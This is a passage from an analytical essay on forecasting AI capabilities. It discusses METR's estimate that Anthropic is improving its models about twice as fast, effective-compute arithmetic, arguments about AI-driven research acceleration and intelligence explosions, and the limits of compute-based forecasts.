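| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The mathematics result came from Google's Minerva. Google began with PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's training compute and scored 8.8%, less than the panel had forecast. Further training on mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%. Letting the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. The panel's error therefore came from what Google did after general pretraining, and a perfect forecast of the size of the largest run would not have prevented it.

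The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and checked the results three years later in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting other events. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported such scores in July 2025. Four related outcomes are too few to measure forecasting skill precisely, but both groups underestimated progress on all four.

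People who follow AI closely made a similar mistake in 2026. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Zvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. An outside forecaster using that report would have started from too low a figure.

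This record is a reason to raise forecasts of AI abilities and make them less certain, but not to expect large jumps from single runs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) is a better starting point for estimating such jumps. It measures each jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to reach the same point. In nearly 40 trends, AI Impacts found ten events that had clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. These included the first nuclear weapons, for explosive power by weight, and the 1858 steamship *Great Eastern*, for ship size, though it later failed as a passenger liner.

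Century-sized jumps are rare, since the study found only ten across so many trends, some covering centuries. They were probably rarer than that count suggests, because AI Impacts included many trends in which somebody already suspected a jump. But a surprise in AI needs to be worth only six months to count as timeline-affecting, and the study provides little evidence about how often jumps that small occur. AI benchmarks also change much faster than most of the trends it covers. The study is a reason to doubt that one run would leap decades ahead, but it is barely relevant to a gain the size of Mythos's.

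### METR's study of Anthropic

METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This is the best evidence of a change of pace rather than a jump. The estimate includes three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to the Indian Express. Without the newest internal results, the figure was about 1.7.

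Besides benchmark scores, METR saw figures for training compute, data efficiency, staff numbers and the cost of running AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Including models from other companies lowers the benchmark estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's early models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The index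 also covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also lists reasons why 1.9 could be too low, such as signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. But it thinks other causes probably played a large part at the start, in late 2025, which agrees with Anthropic's claim that people made the advances behind Mythos. Luisa Rodriguez explains why METR doesn't think those causes are enough in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better versions of themselves). A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not easily keep it going for a year.

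The evidence that METR could publish for the 80% is indirect. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output if the code was as good and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagreed. In informal polls on Slack, employees with the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

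AI was mainly helping people with their research rather than replacing them. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which is about 100 pages long. METR adds that much of the removed material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how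 to go faster.

METR's independence still makes its judgment somewhat more credible. It took no payment from Anthropic and disagreed with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for accelerated research, which the company had denied in August. A forecaster can reasonably treat the acceleration as likely and the 80% as an informed guess.

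### Steady growth and acceleration

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute could still have caused much of the progress, because steady growth in compute can sustain progress without explaining why it sped up.

If benchmark scores rise by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, and effective compute keeps growing 12.6-fold a year, scores will rise at a constant pace. Physical compute accounts for 57% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, but it would accelerate the rise in scores only if its own growth rate increased.

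To make scores rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 12.6^1.9, or about 123, each year. A developer could get there in different ways:

| What changes | Growth in physical compute | Improvement in algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Only compute grows faster | 41-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Only algorithms improve faster | 4.2-fold a year | 29-fold a year |

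These are industry averages rather than Anthropic's private figures, and the AECI may not follow effective compute so neatly. But the calculation suggests that compute is unlikely to explain a sustained doubling of pace, because no developer could increase its training runs 41-fold every year for long.

The algorithms in the last row would have to improve almost ten times as much per year as before. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute. Doubling the pace would therefore require a very large increase in other inputs.

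### Compute for experiments

Compute can affect the pace in a way that the size of training runs doesn't capture. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers with better AI assistance produce more ideas and need more chips to test them. A company whose researchers become faster therefore has a strong reason to expand its compute for experiments too. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

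*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45*

Research labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles it and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. To double the pace through labour alone, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5. If experimental compute doubles as well, doubling labour is enough to double the pace.

In that second case, extra labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, and extra compute for 45%. Applying the same split to the 80% that METR credits to AI would give AI labour itself 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and maintains that this conclusion doesn't depend on the particular formula.

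His argument is consistent with METR's statement about compute, which concerned training compute, but it changes how to divide the credit between compute and AI. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused those chips' contribution too. That contribution can be counted as compute or as AI, depending on what one wants to predict. Somebody forecasting the effect of a limit on experimental compute should use Tadepalli's division, because the limit would slow progress even if the AI assistants stayed just as good.

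The formula also implies that if experimental compute had been growing fourfold a year, progress would have sped up 1.87-fold each year, even with the same researchers and no better tools. Developers' fleets were already growing very fast before October 2025, yet Anthropic's measured pace did not double every year, presumably because ideas became harder to find and this offset most of the benefit. Growth in experimental compute can therefore explain the recent change only if it was faster than when progress was steady. Tadepalli's case rests largely on Anthropic's incentive to expand, which makes faster growth plausible but does not establish that it happened.

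### OpenAI's different explanation

OpenAI, by contrast, credits its acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Both companies could be right. METR measured the scores of Anthropic's finished models, while OpenAI measured the loss of pretrained models, and the companies may have automated different parts of their work.

"Investments in compute" could mean that OpenAI's training runs began to grow faster than before. It could also mean that OpenAI had limited pretraining while it was short of chips, and then started using a much larger fleet. In that case, loss would fall quickly for a few models, then more slowly once the runs were using the whole fleet. New research could instead produce a lasting change of pace. OpenAI has published the losses but not the compute used to reach them, so outsiders can't yet tell which of these happened.

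## How a surprise changes a forecast date

To turn a surprise into a date, a forecaster asks how long ordinary progress would have taken to reach the same point. For a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year, such as compute, the answer is

*years gained = ln(actual ÷ forecast) ÷ ln(growth factor per year)*

Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the forecast compute. If the compute used in leading runs grows fivefold a year, the industry would otherwise have reached that size 1.4 years later. It would have matched the model's abilities sooner, because algorithms would have improved in the meantime and a smaller run would have been enough. If better algorithms add a factor of three each year, effective compute, which combines the two, grows 15-fold a year. The model's abilities then arrive 0.85 years early, and forecasts of abilities should use that figure.

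The ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points each year, so the forecaster divides the extra points by that number to get the extra years of progress. For a time horizon, the forecaster counts the extra doublings instead.

| Surprise | Rate in round numbers | Time gained | Time gained at current rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute, against growth in compute alone | 5-fold a year | 17 months | 19 months (4.2-fold a year) |
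| 10 times the compute, against growth in effective compute | 15-fold a year | 10 months | 11 months (12.6-fold a year) |
| 5 extra ECI points | 15 points a year | 4 months | 3.7–4.3 months (14–16.4 points a year) |
| A time horizon 4 times longer | Doubling every 4 months | 8 months | About 7 months (doubling every 3.6 months) |

Only the unexpected part of a capability gain changes a forecast date. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra's ECI score by 5 points, but it came out more than two months later, and the trend would have added about 3 points in that time. The surprise was about 2 points, or less than two months of progress at the trend rate.

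The conversions also assume that progress continues from the higher level at its old pace, and that extra compute improves a model as much as an equal gain from algorithms. On those assumptions, using five times as much compute as the trend predicts would bring capabilities 7.6 months sooner, barely enough to count as timeline-affecting. Five times is a generous estimate of the largest step a developer could take at once. If the whole field were progressing 1.9 times as fast, as Anthropic apparently is, the same step would bring capabilities only four months sooner, because other developers would catch up faster.

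### Current rates

The ECI rates are fairly close. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024.

Estimates for the time horizon differ much more. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times, depending on the starting year:

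| Period | Doubling time | Value of a fourfold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107–161) | 8.6 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 5.8 months |

The same jump passes the six-month threshold at two of these rates and just misses it at the third. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous task set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new set had more than twice as many long tasks, but METR timed people on only 5 of these 31 tasks and estimated the human time for the rest.

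Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of how quickly such a forecast can fail. In January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that increase should have taken almost nine months, so Opus 4.6 was more than six months early. If it doubles every four months, Opus 4.6 was only two and a half months early. The estimate was also so uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) that the horizon might have barely increased.

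On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. A work week is 40 hours, so a model released in September had already reached the top of Cotra's likely range for December, although on a different set of tasks.

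A horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) is two doublings beyond that, or about seven months of progress. A surprise can bring this milestone forward by seven months at most, so the nearest milestones can hardly be timeline-affecting under the six-month rule.

### Why a change of pace matters more

If a milestone is 30 ECI points away and scores rise by 15 points a year, it is two years away. A 5-point jump would reduce that to 20 months, and doubling the pace would reduce it to 12.

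A 5-point jump and a doubling of the pace would bring the milestone forward equally if it were 10 points away, or eight months at the normal pace. For a more distant milestone, the faster pace saves more time, provided it lasts. If the pace doubles for only four months and then returns to normal, the model ends up 5 points above the trend, the same as after the jump.

A moderate change in the rate of progress can shift a forecast date more than a large jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought much larger RL runs might raise the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Several developers had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's by then, but he saw no very large jump. However, he found that the horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically.

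At that time GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, a little over six doublings short of a working month. Those doublings would take about 3.6 years at the historical rate and 2.3 years at the faster one. If the faster rate continued, the horizon would reach a working month 15 months earlier, about twice the gain from a fivefold jump in compute.

### Compute for experiments

A one-time increase in compute can lead to a faster pace if the developer spends some of it on experiments that improve its algorithms.

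In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its compute would keep growing at the usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the researchers guessed AI would progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Most thought the main obstacle would be the time and compute that experiments take. One said that the company already had a queue of experiments.

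They expected small experiments to benefit most, because writing the code for one often takes longer than running it. AI could also find subtle bugs, stop unpromising experiments early and choose better ones. But some methods work only in large models. One interviewee thought that training on human ratings, which helped GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

In Greenblatt's formula for research, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so 900 times the labour makes progress in algorithms 42 times faster. If compute growth still contributes 57% of the normal pace, overall progress becomes about 19 times faster, which is near the top of the researchers' range. Most of the range is lower, which implies that compute limits progress more than the formula does. The range is weak evidence, though, because it comes from five guesses about a hypothetical company, and Forethought recruited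 the researchers through its interviewers' own contacts.

A team at the University of Chicago's XLab tested whether small experiments can find the improvements that matter, as its leader describes in an Epoch AI newsletter, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). The team added known improvements to a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured how much more compute the original design would need to reach the same loss. The original would need 3.5 times as much compute to match a model with three improvements that help at any scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory and became useful in larger models, brought no training gain.

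Using earlier research, the team estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. Josephson suggests that improvements of this kind account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from algorithms. If so, a developer with more compute for experiments could find valuable methods that competitors with less would reject after small tests.

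The 99% figure depends almost entirely on the transformer and designs derived from it, and the team did not itself test the transformer at several scales. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that algorithms kept improving even though few companies could afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to show which methods will work at larger scales. Both arguments are reasons to think that steady growth in experimental compute matters more than one record-breaking run.

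### Better models as research assistants

A more capable model can also speed up the research behind its successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had seven months earlier on tasks half as long. Their horizon must have more than doubled in that time, unless staff had started giving them easier work.

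In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that once AI systems match the best human researchers, each tenfold gain in effective compute would let a developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. An improvement of 1.2 standard deviations would take a median professional to about the 88th percentile of the profession.

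He based the figure for ability partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He calls the post speculative and says the estimate has "huge error bars". The post also describes gains from better algorithms, which can make a model cheaper to run. A bigger training run doesn't by itself let the developer run more copies, and a larger model costs more per copy.

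The speedup in research has to be much larger than the speedup in AI progress that it causes. Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast:

1. Training compute contributes part of normal progress and has not accelerated. Algorithms must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Algorithms depend on both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
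3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase grows over time. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, but both figures are rough. OpenAI's staff seem to value their agents less. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. By Greenblatt's formula, those losses would slow research by 15% and 24% respectively, so agents worth that much would make research only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The survey doesn't rule out a larger speedup, because people may be reluctant to offer more of their colleagues or chips even if the agents are worth it.

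### Whether the process could sustain itself

If better AI speeds up research and the research produces still better AI, each improvement could come sooner than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this could happen even with a fixed number of chips, once AI can do all the research itself.

Their argument depends on whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and they think the research effort behind it has grown more slowly. If the number of researchers had doubled every year, for example, each doubling of effort would have brought two doublings of efficiency. When AI does the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then provides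 more than enough labour for the next.

A small change in the returns to research leads to a very different future. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, the doublings take 6, 4.2 and 2.9 months, and so on. Infinitely many would fit into 20 months, though some physical limit would stop the process first. If each doubling takes 30% longer instead, they take 6, 7.8 and 10.1 months, and progress slows down.

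Eth and Davidson consider two main obstacles: fixed compute limits the number of experiments, and each new model takes months to train. They reply that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper and training shorter. But a developer that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't use the same gain to improve the model. The historical rates may also be misleading, because compute for experiments was growing in those years and probably caused some of the progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to researchers.

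METR's study of Anthropic is the best current evidence that the process has begun, though people still direct the research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration keeps compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Her third step is a reason for caution because AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace doubled.

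Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how useful AI is in research. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. An extrapolation from the ECI and METR's benchmark gives task lengths 41 and 33 times longer. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

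Part of Naam's gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate progress. Even so, an AI system that needs frequent supervision can't yet do the independent research that the argument for a self-sustaining process requires.

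### The effect of slower compute growth

The same reasoning can show how much a chip shortage would delay a milestone. Josephson expects limits on hardware, such as export controls, to slow progress without stopping it, but he doesn't estimate the delay. We can get a rough range by assuming either that algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless of compute, or that their improvement slows in the same proportion as compute growth.

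| Growth in training compute | Wait if algorithms are unaffected | Wait if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold a year, as now | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3-fold a year, if runs stop getting longer | 28 months | 31 months |
| 1.5-fold a year, if spending also stops rising | 40 months | 85 months |

If training runs stopped getting longer, a milestone two years away would therefore be delayed by about four to seven months. If spending stopped growing, the delay would be more than a year even on the optimistic assumption. Most of the difference between the two columns comes from the effect on algorithms, so estimates of delays depend on the importance of experimental compute as much as estimates of accelerations do.

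### When the date doesn't move

An ability that arrives sooner than forecast does not bring a milestone forward if the milestone also requires another ability that is expected later. Suppose that automating AI research requires the ability to run experiments, forecast for 2027, and the judgement to choose worthwhile ones, forecast for 2029. If the first ability arrives eight months early, the forecast for automating AI research is still 2029.

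METR's November results suggest that models' judgement may be improving more slowly than their programming. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to check. If so, a fourfold increase in the time horizon on programming tasks could leave the date of fully automated research unchanged.

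A developer can also get ahead of trend temporarily by training its next model early. If it brings forward a run that it had planned for eight months later, and has nothing better to release when those eight months are over, it will be back on trend. Milestones that fall within the eight months come early, but later ones do not move. Bringing the run forward may even slow later progress if it takes chips from experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, a developer that took away half the chips used for experiments for a year would slow its progress in algorithms by 27% and end the year about 1.4 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

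Milestones that depend on people using AI may not arrive sooner either. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, more than most employers could spend on each worker. Developers may also hold models back. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call from Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown. If a developer finishes a model six months early but waits six months to release it, the public gets it on the original date, though the developer's own researchers may be using it in the meantime.

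## Why the answer stays uncertain, and how to state a forecast

Every conversion of extra compute into months depends on how fast algorithms improve, and nobody has measured that rate well. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho collects published estimates that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. (Unlike the usual estimate of threefold, it includes training after pretraining.) The choice of rate decides whether a developer that gets five times the trend's compute moves the date by six months:

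| Yearly gain from better algorithms and data | Growth in effective compute | Time gained from 5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8.4-fold a year | 9.1 months |
| 3-fold | 12.6-fold a year | 7.6 months |
| 10-fold | 42-fold a year | 5.2 months |
| 50-fold | 210-fold a year | 3.6 months |

### Compute, data and algorithms grow together

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement left over after they account for growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The remainder also includes gains from better training data, so Beren Millidge calls the term "algorithmic progress" misleading in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

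Compute, data and algorithms have all improved at once, so several explanations fit the same history. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Suppose that compute has grown fourfold a year and models have become twice as efficient each year. New ideas might have doubled efficiency every year regardless of compute. Or researchers might have found one good design long ago whose advantage grows with the square root of compute, which also doubles every year. The two explanations match the past equally well but disagree about the future:

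| Event | If efficiency depends on time | If efficiency depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| A run gets 5 times the forecast compute | 5 times the effective compute, 9 months early | 11 times the effective compute, 14 months early |
| Compute stops growing for a year | Efficiency still doubles | Efficiency stays the same |

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency could depend on compute. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the network design that transformers replaced. Increasing compute tenfold cut the LSTMs' reducible loss by 14% and the transformers' by 19%, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale,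 88% of this gain came from the move to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, both of which help more in larger runs. In small runs, all the improvements together raised efficiency by a factor of less than 100. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

The estimated total gain of 3,360 could be far off because it extrapolates to about 10^22 FLOP from runs that used at most about 10^18. The fitted curves match those runs almost perfectly, but if the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller than measured, the gain falls to 485, and if it is 25% larger, the gain rises to 35,860.

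The rate of progress also depends on the models used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. By that second measure, there is no progress.

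Ho's earlier estimate had a different weakness. It assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that some have better algorithms and data than others. Ho accepts that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

An experiment can separate the causes by changing one at a time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data gave the same improvement as 12 times the compute, and newer recipes the same as 3.7 times. Together, the newest data and recipe were worth about 15 times the original compute, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains. That is growth of 1.57 times a year, about half the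 usual rate of three times a year.

Patel and Han warn that the balance may differ in large runs. Careful selection of text probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare, while many changes to the training recipe are meant to keep very large runs stable. To settle the question at the frontier, someone would have to spend a frontier budget on training models with outdated methods.

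Even a perfect account of the past might not apply if compute grows more slowly in the future. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for different methods.

### Few runs and little public information

The next record run will be larger than any run used to fit the formula. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted slope depends on the range of compute a researcher chooses, and that a simple power law can't predict where a trend will level off. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that different formulas fitted to the same runs differ in how well they predict larger ones.

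There are also very few examples to learn from. Scaling laws are often based on fewer than 100 models, as Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, and only a handful of those are near the frontier at any time. If one record run in twenty produced a very large jump, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no such jump in ten record runs, so not having seen one is weak evidence that jumps don't happen.

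Luck is hard to measure in frontier runs because developers almost never repeat a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. By contrast, Patel and Han trained at least three copies of each small model for their scaling curves, from different random starting points.

Tests cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test. OpenAI expects important new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but can't say which tests would reveal them. Pachocki (2026) adds in *An Alien Mind* that current algorithms tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Convenient tests can therefore miss an important ability while exaggerating overall progress.

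Finally, Ho says that outside researchers often don't even know a model's training compute, and that there is too little public data on compute used after pretraining to work out a trend.

### What more measurement could settle

More experiments or published results would reduce some of this uncertainty, but the rest will remain until a developer trains the model.

| Unknown | What would reduce the uncertainty beforehand | What only the run can show |
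|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | Disclosure by the developer | Whether the run finishes as planned |
| Loss of the finished model | A series of smaller models, with published losses | Whether the curve bends at the new scale |
| Separate effects of compute, data and algorithms | Old methods and old data tested in larger runs | Whether the results hold at the frontier |
| Gains from longer reasoning | Tests of current models at several budgets | How far the new model keeps improving |
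| New abilities | A wide range of tests, chosen in advance | Which abilities appear, including any that nobody tests for |

Extrapolating from series of smaller models has worked well over moderate increases in compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a scaling law to runs of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, then tested it on a model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run. The law correctly predicted the model's loss and its combined score on a set of benchmarks. Eightfold is more than the unexpected fivefold increase a developer could realistically achieve, though the test used far less compute than frontier training runs.

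Larger runs in the series improve the forecast most. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models for data in tables, reports that every performance measure it considers can be extrapolated reliably given enough results from high-compute runs. It also finds that artificial test data favours larger models, while real data favours longer training. A forecast based on a series of runs can therefore be precise about test performance but misleading about performance in the intended use, if the test differs from that use.

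Even after all this preparation, Pachocki says OpenAI's large training runs "are experiments, and we are sometimes surprised by their results". A developer can test partly trained copies of a model during a run, so it will usually learn of a surprise before outsiders do.

### Whether prediction is impossible in principle

Some people go further and argue that nobody can predict new abilities, however much they measure. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two versions of the idea that scale produces intelligence. The weak version, that loss falls as a power of compute, is testable because it would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew. The strong version is that unexpected abilities emerge as loss falls. They consider this untestable because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so no result could contradict it.

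Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument is a good reason to distrust vague forecasts of emergence, but it doesn't show that specific forecasts must fail. A forecaster could name an ability, a test and a date, and the result would show whether the forecast was right. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for such predictions. They also doubt that existing tests measure the abilities people care about, which is a practical problem that better tests could reduce.

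Pachocki thinks many AI abilities will stay unpredictable until researchers have a satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned to new situations. He thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

Combined scores have often been predictable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the relationship between scale and performance has held over six orders of magnitude, but that this regularity may break down beyond current experience. Hooker, who is sceptical of such forecasts, accepts that code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but says other abilities have been erratic.

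A model's total score on a benchmark can be easier to predict than which tasks it will solve. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks that current models fail, and the next model has a 10% chance of learning each one. If the tasks are independent, it will probably learn between 28 and 52 of them. But if one missing skill blocks all 400, the model may learn none of them or nearly all of them, and predicting the total requires predicting whether it will learn that skill. Forecasts of combined scores are therefore most reliable when the tasks require different skills.

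### Hooker's case against compute as a measure

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that training compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do, and so for the risk it poses. She was criticizing compute thresholds, which give extra duties to developers whose models use more than a set amount of training compute. When she wrote in July 2024, the European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a US executive order set one of 10^26.

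Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credits better data and training methods, and techniques such as search tools and longer reasoning, which add little or no training compute. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that she has since restated her case in *On the slow death of scaling*.

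Part of this evidence concerns model size, which isn't the same as compute. Training a small model on enough text can take as much compute as training a much larger one. The comparisons also mix models from different developers and years, so they don't show what happens when one developer uses the same training recipe with more compute. Hooker doesn't deny that more compute usually helps, and she calls scale the most "de-risked" tool for improving models.

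Progress in algorithms also depends partly on compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers got most of the benefit from the best algorithms by using them in larger runs. Pachocki says that important new algorithms tend to come from people with access to a lot of compute, and that over several years AI keeps improving as developers use larger computers. *Is AI progress slowing down?* calls it premature to declare model scaling over.

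Hooker's argument is stronger against fixed thresholds. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer can match today's 10^26 FLOP model with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A rule set at 10^26 would not cover either of the later models. She proposes adjusting the threshold each year, for example to cover the top 5–10% of models on an index of several measures. Compute could be one of the measures, but not the only one.

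Compute remains useful to forecasters because it is one of the few things anyone can know before a run ends. They should use it to predict how much a given training recipe will improve, not to rank models built in different ways. Ranking by training compute would put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, which did better with less.

### Writing the forecast

A usable forecast has four parts:

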